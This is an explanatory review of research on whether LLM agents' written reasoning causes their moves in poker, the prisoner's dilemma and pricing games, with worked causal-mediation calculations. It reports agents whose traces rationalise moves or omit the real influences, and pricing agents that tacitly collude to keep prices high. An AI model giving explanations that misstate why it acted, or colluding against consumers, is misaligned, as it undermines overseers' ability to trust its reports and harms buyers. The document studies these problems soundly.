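# Does a language-model agent's written reasoning cause its moves? Causal methods and evidence from strategic games

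## What it means for written reasoning to cause a move

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text. It becomes an LLM agent when someone gives it a situation, lets it choose an action and shows it the result. The situation might be a hand of poker, a market in which the agent sets a price, or the record of earlier rounds in a repeated game. Before acting, many agents write a passage, sometimes thousands of words long, that describes the position, weighs the options and settles on one. Researchers call this passage the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It usually ends with a conclusion such as "I will cooperate", and the agent then submits the action itself in the format the game requires.

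A trace reads like an account of why the agent acted, and people use it as one. Developers read traces to find out what went wrong, social scientists who simulate people with LLM agents read them as motives, and safety researchers want to monitor them for warning signs. These uses depend on causal faithfulness, the degree to which the reasons in a trace are the ones that produced the action. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that monitoring a trace is useful only if the trace shapes the output. A model could choose a move from the position alone and then write an argument that has no effect on the choice. Or the argument could substantially influence the move but omit the deciding consideration.

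Reading more traces, however carefully, will not tell these cases apart. Researchers have to change something and see whether the move changes with it.

### Why researchers use games

Suppose an agent negotiating a contract writes that it conceded on price to keep the other side at the table. Nobody can compute whether the concession was correct, so it is hard to judge even whether the stated reason supports it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, contrasts this with Texas Hold'em, where an experimenter can calculate a reasonable reference action for every decision from the strength of the hand and the amount needed to stay in. Wang uses a simplified rule because computing an exact equilibrium for multiplayer poker is infeasible at that scale, but a fixed rule is enough to check a trace's arithmetic and logic.

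Games also give the experimenter control over what the agent cannot see. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, chose their games partly because they could set the hidden facts (an opponent's strategy, a private card) and so knew the truth that the agent was trying to infer. The choice of game also matters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used four-in-a-row, a less familiar board game, rather than chess or Go because those two are so common in the training data that a model could recall a good move instead of working it out.

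The most important advantage for causal work is replay. Because a game position is a short piece of text, a researcher can save it, give it to the same model a hundred times, then change a single line and run the model again. Unlike a human player, a model that starts afresh from the saved text does not remember the earlier attempts.

### One game worked through

The prisoner's dilemma covers most of the game theory needed for the later experiments. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoff matrix below lists what each player receives for every combination of choices, with the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

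| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given its belief about what the other player will do. In a single round of this game, the best response is to defect whatever the agent believes, because defecting yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

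Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma changes the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length, which he noted can be treated as having a fixed chance of ending after each round. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, gave an LLM agent a game of this second kind, with the payoffs above and a prompt stating a 70% chance of another round.

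Take an opponent who cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the agent's previous move, a strategy that game theorists call tit for tat. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round that takes place. The second round happens with probability 0.7, the third with probability 0.7 × 0.7, and so on, so the expected total is

3 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10.

An agent that always defects collects 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because the opponent now defects as well:

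5 + 0.7 × (1 / 0.3) ≈ 7.33.

A player could instead defect once, accept a single punishment and go back to cooperating. That gives 5 + 0 + 0.7² × 10 = 9.9, slightly less than the 10 from steady cooperation. No other plan beats steady cooperation either, so it is a best response to a copying opponent, and two players who copy each other are in equilibrium. If the chance of another round were below two thirds, defecting once would earn more than steady cooperation.

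If the opponent cooperates no matter what, instead of copying the agent, always defecting earns 5 / 0.3 ≈ 16.7 and always cooperating still earns 10, so the best response changes from cooperating to defecting. But if the agent has cooperated in every round so far, both kinds of opponent will have cooperated in every round too, so the record alone does not determine the right move. The agent also needs a belief about which kind of opponent it faces, and it appears to form such beliefs in its reasoning trace.

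The example also shows that an action alone reveals little about its cause. An agent may cooperate because it inferred that its opponent copies its moves, because training left it with a habit of cooperating, or because it misread the payoffs.

### Tokens, layers and activations

How a model produces text determines where a trace could enter the process. In outline, the model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position, it holds a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The numbers at any stage are called the model's activations, or hidden states. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a mid-sized model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, 5,120 numbers in each list and 48 layers.

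After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces both the whole trace and the action that follows it, one token at a time.

A researcher can therefore often observe a decision without counting moves over hundreds of replays. If the next token must be either "Cooperate", with score c, or "Defect", with score d, then

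probability of cooperating = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵈ).

A lead of about 1.4 logits for "Cooperate" corresponds to a probability of 80%. An edit to the trace that lowers this probability to 60% has had an effect, even though "Cooperate" is still the most likely move.

Once the model has written a reasoning trace, the trace is part of its input, and the model can use it to generate later tokens just as it uses the rules of the game. But the description of the game is still in the input, and the model still has the activations it computed from that description before it began reasoning. When the model writes its action, it can draw on either source, and nothing in its design requires it to use the trace.

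### The causal graph

A causal graph can show the situation an agent faces, the trace it writes and the action it takes, with arrows for the possible influences between them. The situation influences the trace. For example, an agent facing a hostile opponent tends to write about hostility. The trace influences the action if the model uses what it has written. The situation also influences the action directly, through any route that bypasses the trace.

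That last arrow is why agreement between trace and action proves little about whether the trace caused the action. An agent might cooperate by reflex whenever the opponent's last move was friendly, and also tend to write warm, trusting paragraphs about friendly opponents. Its traces would predict its moves almost perfectly, but it would play the same way without them, because the situation is a common cause of both. In an intervention, the experimenter avoids this problem by changing one part of the process, holding the rest fixed and observing what follows. Changing the trace while keeping the situation fixed tests only the arrow from trace to action.

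The stated conclusion divides the path from trace to action into two steps, from the reasoning to the conclusion and from the conclusion to the submitted move. An agent can reason towards one move and announce another, or announce one and submit another. Wang measures these steps separately. A causal test that replaces the whole trace, including the conclusion, cannot show whether the agent was influenced by the argument or only by the stated conclusion.

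### Splitting an influence in two

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates a graph of this shape with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill may promote clots chemically, but it also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy promotes clots. Because the two effects oppose each other, the pill's overall effect could be close to zero even if each is strong. The situation's effect on an agent's move through the trace could likewise oppose its effect through other routes, which is a reason to measure the routes separately.

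The definitions need one piece of notation. Let P(s, r) be the probability that the agent cooperates when the prompt shows situation s and the trace in front of it is one that the agent wrote in situation r. Normally s and r are the same. An experimenter can make them differ by pasting in a trace from elsewhere. To estimate P(s, r), one has the agent write many traces in situation r, places each of them after the prompt for situation s, and averages the resulting probabilities of cooperating. For two situations, labelled 1 and 0, the three effects are:

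- total effect = P(1, 1) − P(0, 0)
- direct effect = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)
- mediated effect = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)

The total effect is the change in the agent's move when the situation switches from 0 to 1 and the agent writes its reasoning, or trace, freely. The direct effect, which bypasses the trace, is the change in the move when the situation switches from 0 to 1 but the agent keeps the traces from situation 0. The mediated effect, which passes through the trace, is the change in the move when the situation stays at 1 and only the traces switch from those of situation 0 to those of situation 1.

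In this invented example, the opponent cooperated in the last round in situation 1 and defected in situation 0. The table gives the agent's rate of cooperation.

| | Trace from situation 1 | Trace from situation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shows situation 1 | 80% | 35% |
| Prompt shows situation 0 | not yet measured | 20% |

The total effect is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Giving the agent the friendly situation with the unfriendly trace yields 35%, so the direct effect is 35 − 20 = 15 points and the mediated effect is 80 − 35 = 45. Three quarters of the situation's influence on this imaginary agent therefore passes through its written reasoning. Because the result is a matter of degree, labeling the reasoning "faithful" or "unfaithful" would discard most of the information.

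Suppose the empty cell holds 50%, meaning that the agent cooperates half the time when the prompt shows the hostile situation and the trace comes from the friendly one. Exchanging the traces in the hostile situation then changes cooperation by 50 − 20 = 30 points, compared with 45 points in the friendly situation. Both figures are correct. In this example a friendly trace has more effect when the history supports it, so the size of the mediated effect depends on the situation in which the traces are exchanged. The two calculations would agree only if the empty cell held 65%. Pearl proves the general relation between them and shows that direct and indirect effects measured from the same starting point are guaranteed to add up to the total effect in linear models, where influences simply sum. That guarantee doesn't cover language models, which are very far from linear.

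Papers also use "indirect effect" for different quantities. In 1992, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland named the pure direct effect (15 points here) and the total indirect effect (45 points here), as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. Pearl renamed the pure direct effect "natural", but his indirect effect is the 30-point figure. Anyone comparing two papers' "indirect effects" has to check which exchange each paper used.

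Experimenters can also fix the trace at a text they choose, perhaps one they wrote themselves, and vary only the situation. Pearl calls the resulting effect on the move a controlled direct effect, and it can depend heavily on the text. The situation has a large effect if the trace is "I will copy whatever my opponent did last", because the agent has to look up the last move in the prompt, but it may have no effect if the trace is "I will defect whatever happened". In the copying case, the direct effect is large even though the trace strongly influences the move by making the agent consult the prompt. A large direct effect is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning has no influence on the move.

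These quantities are often impossible to measure in people, because one would have to know what a patient would have done under the other treatment. Pearl notes that this means testing the same patient twice. Researchers can do this with an LLM agent if they can write into its trace and restart the model from there. Commercial services often show users only a summary of the trace, so much of this work relies on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied mediation analysis to chains of thought on question-answering tasks and found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given an altered chain.

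### Four questions that people run together

"Is the reasoning real?" can mean at least four things. An experiment that answers one of them may leave the others untouched.

A plausible trace is coherent and would convince a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind an output. They argued that human judges can assess only plausibility, since a judge who already understood the process would not need the explanation. Using software as the judge does not solve this problem. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used a classifier to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences in traces from seven models on four sets of problems. Across the 28 combinations, coherence had no statistically significant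 correlation with correct answers or with any of their other measures. They could have missed a modest correlation with so few data points, but coherence was clearly not a strong sign that an answer was right, let alone that the trace had caused it.

One way to test whether having a trace changes the action is to compare an agent that writes before it moves with the same agent when it must answer at once. Models often do better with a trace, but this alone does not show that the written argument caused the improvement. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) explains that every extra token gives the model another pass of computation, so the gain could come from the words, from the additional computation, or from changes in the activations that merely accompany the words. According to the paper, the evidence would favour the words if changing a relevant step changed the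 answer systematically, if padding of equal length with no relevant content did not bring the same benefit, and if the model's commitment to an answer followed the text instead of being settled in the activations beforehand.

The mediated effect concerns whether the content of the trace changes the action, and testing it requires editing the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and let them continue writing. It used 50 queries and 100 responses per query in each condition, enough to detect shifts in how often an expected item appeared in the answer. The inserted text influenced the outputs.

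Other tests find traces that have little causal effect. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) kept the text unchanged but replaced the activations at the trace's tokens, then compared the damage with the damage from similar replacements elsewhere. In some cases the trace's contribution was close to zero even though the text looked reasonable. The contribution varied across models and tasks, so a result from arithmetic problems gives little guidance about poker.

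An edit that doesn't change the model's move or answer is also ambiguous evidence. The trace may have had no effect, or the model may have noticed the planted error and corrected it, which requires using the trace quite closely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* altered a single step, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. A model trained for reasoning habitually checked its own work, which kept the errors from spreading. An experimenter who looked only at the final answer could have wrongly concluded that the text had no effect.

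A trace can steer an action without naming the real reasons for it. Another invented agent slightly favours whichever option the prompt lists first. The prompt lists "cooperate" first, so the agent begins its trace by looking for the merits of cooperating. It finds some, writes them down and cooperates because of them. Swapping in a different trace changes the move, so the mediated effect is large. But the trace never mentions the order of the options, and reversing that order would have produced an equally sensible case for defecting. Similarly, in the experiment with inserted hints, the hints changed the models' answers, but the models did not acknowledge them.

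Testing a stated reason requires varying what it mentions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a model's self-description as honest when it matches how the model behaves across a set of related inputs. If an agent explains that it cooperates because the opponent copies its moves, it should start defecting when shown a history in which the opponent kept cooperating after being betrayed. If it continues to cooperate, the stated reason was probably not why it cooperated before. However, the agent may have found a different reason in the new situation, so its new trace would need the same test.

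## Whether agents do what they say: evidence from poker

A researcher can compare a reasoning trace with the action that follows it without editing either one. Agreement between them is weak evidence that the reasoning caused the action, but the comparison can show when an agent's move contradicts its reasoning and where the two diverge. In poker, much of this checking uses two quantities, equity and pot odds.

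### Equity and pot odds

In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. Players bet before any shared card appears (preflop), after the first three (the flop), after the fourth (the turn) and after the fifth (the river). A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the bet, or raise it. If there is no bet to match, a player can check, which means staying in the hand without betting.

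A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if the betting stopped and the dealer turned over the remaining cards. A computer estimates it by dealing the unseen cards at random several hundred times and counting the wins. Pot odds are the amount a player must put in to call, divided by the pot plus that amount.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, including the opponent's bet, and calling costs 20. A player with equity E wins 100 chips with probability E and otherwise loses 20, so the average gain from calling is

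100E − 20(1 − E) = 120E − 20 chips.

The expected gain from calling is positive when E is above 20/120, or 16.7%, which is the pot odds. A player with 42% equity would gain 30.4 chips on average by calling and nothing by folding. The calculation ignores later betting and does not show whether a raise would earn more.

### From the stated conclusion to the action

Wang seated four agents at a simulated table. All four ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. One was told only to play well, another to reason step by step, and a third to play in a tight, aggressive style, while the fourth was given the pot-odds rule. Only the step-by-step agent had to write out its reasoning. It ended that reasoning with a line headed DECISION, then submitted its action in a fixed format. Wang ran 200 hands with each of three models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite,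 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which its developer trained to reason before answering. Each player started every hand with 10,000 chips, so losses in one hand did not affect the next.

Wang then checked whether the submitted action matched the stated conclusion, using two programs to find the conclusion. The first searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", which gave mismatch rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. The second read only the DECISION line, which gave rates of 0.7% for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Flash-Lite.

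The two measurements differ because people and models also write about options they don't choose. For example, a trace might read, "I should raise here. With a weaker hand it would be best to call." The phrase-searching program tended to take the last match, so it would record "call" and, when the agent raised, report a contradiction that does not exist. It also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's traces. The choice of program changed the measured rate of unfaithfulness more than tenfold here, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers extracted the conclusion from each trace.

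The low figures also need careful interpretation. The DECISION line comes right before the action, so an agent only has to repeat a word it has just written. Wang's result shows that these agents rarely abandon an announced decision at the last moment, but it doesn't show how they reached that decision. Writing the line may also make them more consistent.

### From the reasoning to the stated conclusion

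Wang examined the earlier step by having Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner fill in four labelled lines before acting. EQUITY and POT_ODDS held the agent's own estimates. RULE held the prompt's rule, which was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. DECISION held the conclusion. A program could check whether the conclusion followed from the agent's numbers, and whether those numbers were close to the results of a simulation of 500 random deals.

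Wang sorted the decisions that differed from the reference action into three kinds. In some, the agent had badly misjudged its inputs. In others, it had reasonable inputs and the right rule but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. The rest were close enough to a threshold that a small error in the estimate would change the answer.

| Share of classifiable errors | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
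|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one logged hand, the agent misapplied the rule. It put its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167, the same pot odds as in the example above. Adding the 0.05 margin gives a raising threshold of 0.217. The agent's equity was nearly twice that, so its rule required a raise, but it did not raise. An earlier version of the paper includes a trace with the same equity but pot odds of 0.25. In that trace, the agent correctly calculated the threshold as 0.30, judged 0.42 to be "not significantly above" it, and called.

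In 99.5% of its misapplications, Haiku chose a more cautious action than its rule required, whereas poor arithmetic would produce mistakes that were too bold as well as too timid. To test whether the hedging contributed, Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand or second thoughts about the rule. Misapplication fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. This suggests that hedging accounts for about half of the problem, although the intervention was on the instructions rather than on the trace.

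How much this contradiction weakens the trace as an explanation depends on which part of the trace we take as the agent's reason. The rule came from Wang, and the prompt specified the line in which the agent restated it. When the agent then writes that its hand is too weak to raise, it gives a second reason, and its move follows reasonably well from that one. Many good players would share the doubt, because the rule ignores position and all later betting. So the trace does contradict itself, but the agent's stated doubt about its hand may still explain the move.

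DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule, but it had trouble estimating equity. Its estimates were within 0.15 of the simulation in 64.2% of decisions, compared with 68.8% for Haiku. That tolerance is generous, since a difference of 0.05 separates calling from raising. Four fifths of DeepSeek-Reasoner's larger errors were underestimates, so a similar caution may have affected its equity estimates rather than its application of the rule. The comparison between the models is also uneven because Wang's program could read all the labelled lines in 95% of Haiku's responses but only 62% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's, which sometimes stopped before giving the labelled answer.

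Giving an agent the rule without asking for written work did not reliably help. Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions when given the rule, 53.1% when given the bare request, and 61.0% when asked to reason step by step. The agent given the rule came last with Flash-Lite, at 49.3%, and first with DeepSeek-Reasoner, at 59.9%, though the four DeepSeek-Reasoner agents did not differ significantly. Wang treats even the Haiku differences as only suggestive, because decisions within one hand share cards and opponents and so are not independent.

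### The knowing-doing gap

These results seem at first to conflict with *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which reported a "knowing–doing gap" in which agents reason soundly and then act otherwise. The study used Limit Texas Hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, and Leduc Hold'em, a miniature game with a six-card deck. GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 traces from each of five models for consistency between reasoning and action. A trace scored 0 if it clearly pointed to a different action, 1 if it was mixed or ambiguous, and 2 if it unambiguously supported the action. Average scores ranged from 1.53 for the small model Qwen2.5-3B in Leduc to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini in Limit Hold'em.

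An average score below 2 can occur without any contradiction. An average of 1.85 over 20 traces means that the judge deducted three points in total. The judge could have deducted them for three traces that weighed two options without clearly favouring either, or for one flat contradiction and one ambiguous trace. Poker often requires weighing close options, so some of the reported gap may come from undecided reasoning.

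The two studies also measure different steps. Lin and colleagues compared the body of the reasoning with the action and did not record the stated conclusion separately. If an agent argued for folding, announced a raise and then raised, their judge would score it as inconsistent, whereas Wang's comparison of conclusion and action would count it as a match. Wang's decomposition would place the mismatch between the reasoning and the conclusion, which is where he found most mismatches. The findings are therefore compatible, though the studies used different models, and Lin and colleagues' agents wrote no DECISION line that might have committed them to an action.

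The traces that Lin and colleagues print show why this division matters. Their main text describes Qwen2.5-3B recognising a weak hand, judging a fold to be best and then raising. But in the full trace in their appendix, for a nearly identical hand, the model calls the two of clubs and the ten of hearts a "suited connector", although they have different suits and are eight ranks apart. It concludes that raising is optimal and raises, so its action follows from its reasoning, even though the reasoning is poor.

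GPT-4o's printed trace is stranger because its stated conclusion conflicts with both the action and most of the argument. Holding a king and a ten of different suits, the model writes that the hand is not strong enough to continue profitably and that folding would save chips. It then gives calling as the optimal decision, but submits a fold. A check that compared only the stated conclusion with the action would count this as a failure to act on the reasoning, even though the fold agrees with most of the argument. All three parts were also misguided in some way, since the hand had about 60% equity and the argument treated it as weak.

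Lin and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on expert-style traces and rewarded it for moves that a poker-solving program favoured. In Leduc, its consistency score rose from 1.68 to 1.86, while its factual accuracy score remained lower, rising from 0.86 to 1.06. In one printed hand, the trained model writes a long argument that calling is the unique equilibrium action, then answers "call". The action matches the reasoning, but both are wrong because the prompt lists only folding, checking and raising as legal.

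### Three views of a decision

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, whose first author is not the Wang of the two-step study, collected more material at each decision. They call their material first-person, second-person and third-person views:

- The first-person view is the agent's own account. Before acting, it writes a sentence or two and fills in short fields, such as whether its hand is weak, medium or strong and whether it aims to limit losses or to bluff.
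- The second-person view is a profile of each opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance. The agent revises the profile after each hand and sees it again in later prompts.
- The third-person view is an audit. A language model compares the explanation with the cards, the bet and the action, and a fixed set of rules provides a second opinion.

Six models played 50 matches of 30 hands against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles. Language-model auditors judged 43% of 2,427 explanations to be likely rationalisations, or stories made up to justify the action. The rate was 31% preflop, 61% on the flop and 65% on the river. It was 77% for high-risk actions and 38% for other actions. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

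However, an auditor sees only the text and the game record, so it cannot observe the process that produced the move. It was also instructed to mark down explanations that left out the agent's attitude to risk or ignored the opponent profiles, so some of the supposed rationalisations may just be incomplete explanations. The rule-based audit flagged all 278 risky bets, so it could not distinguish good explanations of them from bad ones. The auditors were also less reliable in the rounds where they flagged most. Against a stricter set of numerical rules, their scores had rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.39 overall, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on the river. Explanations may well get worse after the flop, but part of the measured rise could come from the auditors.

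The changes to opponent profiles come closer to a causal test. Wang and colleagues altered one trait score in the prompt, left the wording unchanged, and had the model decide again. Each change moved the score by 2.5 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn 0.50 into 0.92 or 0.08. Averaged across models, the new decision differed from the original in 26% of cases when they changed aggressiveness and 27% when they changed risk tolerance. They report that 88–89% of outcomes were consistent with the expected direction. The profile is a verbal belief, meaning one the model has stated about its opponent. Testing whether the model's activations encode the same belief would require reading its internal states.

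The control makes those percentages weaker evidence than they look. The experimenters also reran the same decisions with the profile unchanged, 50 times per model, to see how much they varied by chance. The table shows how often the decision differed from the original.

| Model | Aggressiveness score raised | Score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 15.9% | 15.3% |
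| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 26.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9% | 27.2% |

The rates differ by more than a percentage point only for Llama 4 Maverick. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are similar, but base their argument on the direction of the changes. Random changes should favour no direction, they argue, but the ones they observed matched the edits.

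The detailed results give that argument little support. If the agents used the aggressiveness score, raising and lowering it should push their play in opposite directions. But in five of the six models, both edits moved the folding rate in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, folded about five percentage points less often after either edit.

The figure of 88–89% may also be mostly due to chance. If unchanged decisions count as consistent, random changes in 26% of decisions, half of them in the wrong direction, would give 87% consistency even if the profile had no influence. The results for individual models fit this explanation. When the risk-tolerance score was increased, Llama 4 Maverick changed 40.4% of its decisions. Random changes at that rate would give 79.8% consistency, and the reported figure is 78.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed 13.5%, which would give 93.3% by chance,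 and the reported figure is 93.4%. The experiment therefore does not show whether the written profiles influence these agents' moves.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

A poker agent could decide to call as soon as it reads its cards, like the agent that cooperates by reflex, and then write a paragraph and DECISION line that agree with that choice. Wang's comparison of conclusion and action would show a perfect match, even though the reasoning didn't cause the call. This could happen even when the agent writes its reasoning before its action, as it does with both Wang's step-by-step prompt and TriEx.

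A mismatch is no easier to interpret. GPT-4o announced a call but folded, and its preceding argument for folding may have caused the fold. If so, the trace caused the action, but the consistency check counted it as a failure.

Lin and colleagues' benchmark for expert reasoning incidentally shows that written reasoning can match a move without causing it. To calibrate their judge, they used 20 professional-style traces written by GPT-5, using a template that supplies a solver's preferred actions and asks for an explanation of the move. The solver had computed its strategy without any written argument, so the explanations could not have caused it. All 20 traces still received the maximum score for consistency between reasoning and action. To test whether a trace produced its move, researchers need to replace the reasoning and let the agent decide again.

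## Comparing stated reasons with behaviour in pricing games

In poker, a researcher can check an agent's reasoning one hand at a time. In a pricing game, one agent sets hundreds of prices in the same market, so the researcher can also work out which facts its prices vary with and compare them with the facts cited in its reasoning traces.

### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products. In each round they choose prices simultaneously, a formula converts the prices into sales, and both firms see the result. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, gave the game to LLM agents. In their version, a firm that charges p against a rival charging q wins a market share of

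exp(8 − 4p) / [exp(8 − 4p) + exp(8 − 4q) + 1],

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (p − 1) times its share.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives two benchmark prices for this market. The competitive price, 1.473, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, 1.925, gives the two firms the highest combined profit. Each firm earns 0.223 per round if both charge the competitive price and 0.337 if both charge the monopoly price.

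The firms face much the same conflict as players in the prisoner's dilemma. If both charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.65, that firm earns 0.412 that round and its rival earns 0.195. But if the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the first firm can earn no more than 0.223 in each later round. Over ten rounds it makes at most about 2.42, compared with 3.37 if it had kept its price at 1.925. Firms can therefore keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion.

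Lee and Park measure the outcome with a collusiveness score:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Two firms with an average profit of 0.280 per round have Δ = (0.280 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.5, halfway between the competitive and monopoly profits. A negative Δ means that they earn less than they would at the competitive price. Δ depends only on profits, so it does not measure what either firm intended.

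### Two graphs of one agent

Lee and Park ran nine models, each against copies of itself, in runs of 300 rounds. In every round, the prompt gave the agent both firms' previous prices and its own total profit, and the agent reasoned step by step before naming a price. The prompt stressed long-run profit in all runs, and in half of them it also reminded the agent that a lower price may attract the competitor's customers.

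The stated causal graph showed the causes and effects that the agent cited in its traces. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, read each trace and listed its causal claims about eight variables, including the agent's own price, the competitor's price and the risk of a price war. For example, if at least 5 of the 300 traces contained the claim that the competitor's price affects the agent's profit, the graph included an arrow from the competitor's price to the agent's profit.

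Lee and Park built the behavioural causal graph from the recorded prices, sales and profits alone. They mainly used the test for Granger causality, which Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One variable Granger-causes another if its past values improve a forecast based on the other's own past. To test whether a rival's price Granger-caused an agent's price, they fitted one forecast from the agent's earlier prices and a second that also used the rival's, going back up to five rounds. If the second was significantly more accurate, they drew an arrow from the rival's price to the agent's. They also ran PCMCI+, an algorithm that searches for other variables that could explain a link, accounts for them, and tests whether the link remains. It can also detect links within a single round. They included an arrow in the graph if either method found it.

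Some models mention many more variables than others, so Lee and Park restricted both graphs to four that every model cited: own price, competitor's price, own demand and own profit. Four variables form six pairs. The overlap score is the number of pairs that both graphs connect, divided by the number that at least one connects. The direction score is the share of those common pairs whose arrows point the same way. The two combine into a single score:

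structural faithfulness = (3 × overlap + 2 × direction + 1) / 6.

GPT-5's overlap of 0.917 and direction score of 0.935 give 0.937. Two graphs with nothing in common would still score 0.167.

An agent could correctly cite its rival's price as a cause and still misdescribe its response, for instance by claiming to match the price when it undercuts. Lee and Park therefore compared intentions separately. They used the wording of each trace to classify it as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if the two were about equal. This gives two sets of proportions, P for the traces and Q for the prices. With M as their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

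½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

summed over the three categories. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. If half of an agent's traces are competitive and half neutral, while 10% of its prices are competitive and 90% neutral, the divergence is 0.15.

The measure compares totals, so it does not account for timing. An agent that wrote competitively only in the first half of a game and priced competitively only in the second half would score a perfect 0. The measure also treats matching a rival's high price as neutral, although matching is how firms keep prices high.

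### Results for two and three firms

The table shows the two-firm results, averaged over both prompts. The corrected Δ column fixes an error in the benchmark profits.

| Model | Runs | Published Δ | Corrected Δ | Structural faithfulness | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.678 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.232 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.861 | 0.029 |
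| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.892 | 0.226 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10 | −0.298 | −0.69 | 0.856 | 0.333 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6 | −0.815 | −1.30 | 0.773 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | −0.887 | −1.38 | 0.681 | 0.334 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 10 | −1.134 | −1.67 | 0.699 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | −2.196 | −2.90 | 0.672 | 0.352 |

Lee and Park calculated the benchmark profits with a formula that omits the market's price sensitivity, the factor of 4 in the exponents above. Their formula gives a competitive profit of 0.183 instead of 0.223 and a collusive profit of 0.316 instead of 0.337. On their scale, two firms that charge the competitive price therefore score 0.30 instead of 0, and perfect collusion scores 1.16 instead of 1. The highest value in their round-by-round results is also 1.16. After the correction, the order of the models stays the same, but only the three proprietary models earn more than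 the competitive profit, and Haiku barely does.

Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model but had one of the lowest structural faithfulness scores, while GPT-5 had the highest and kept profits above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that collusion and faithfulness are separate. They report a rank correlation of −0.30 between Δ and structural faithfulness, but their published scores give +0.50. Neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.7 with nine models. Excluding Sonnet 4.5 raises the rank correlation to 0.95, so among the other eight models, those with higher profits almost always had more faithful traces.

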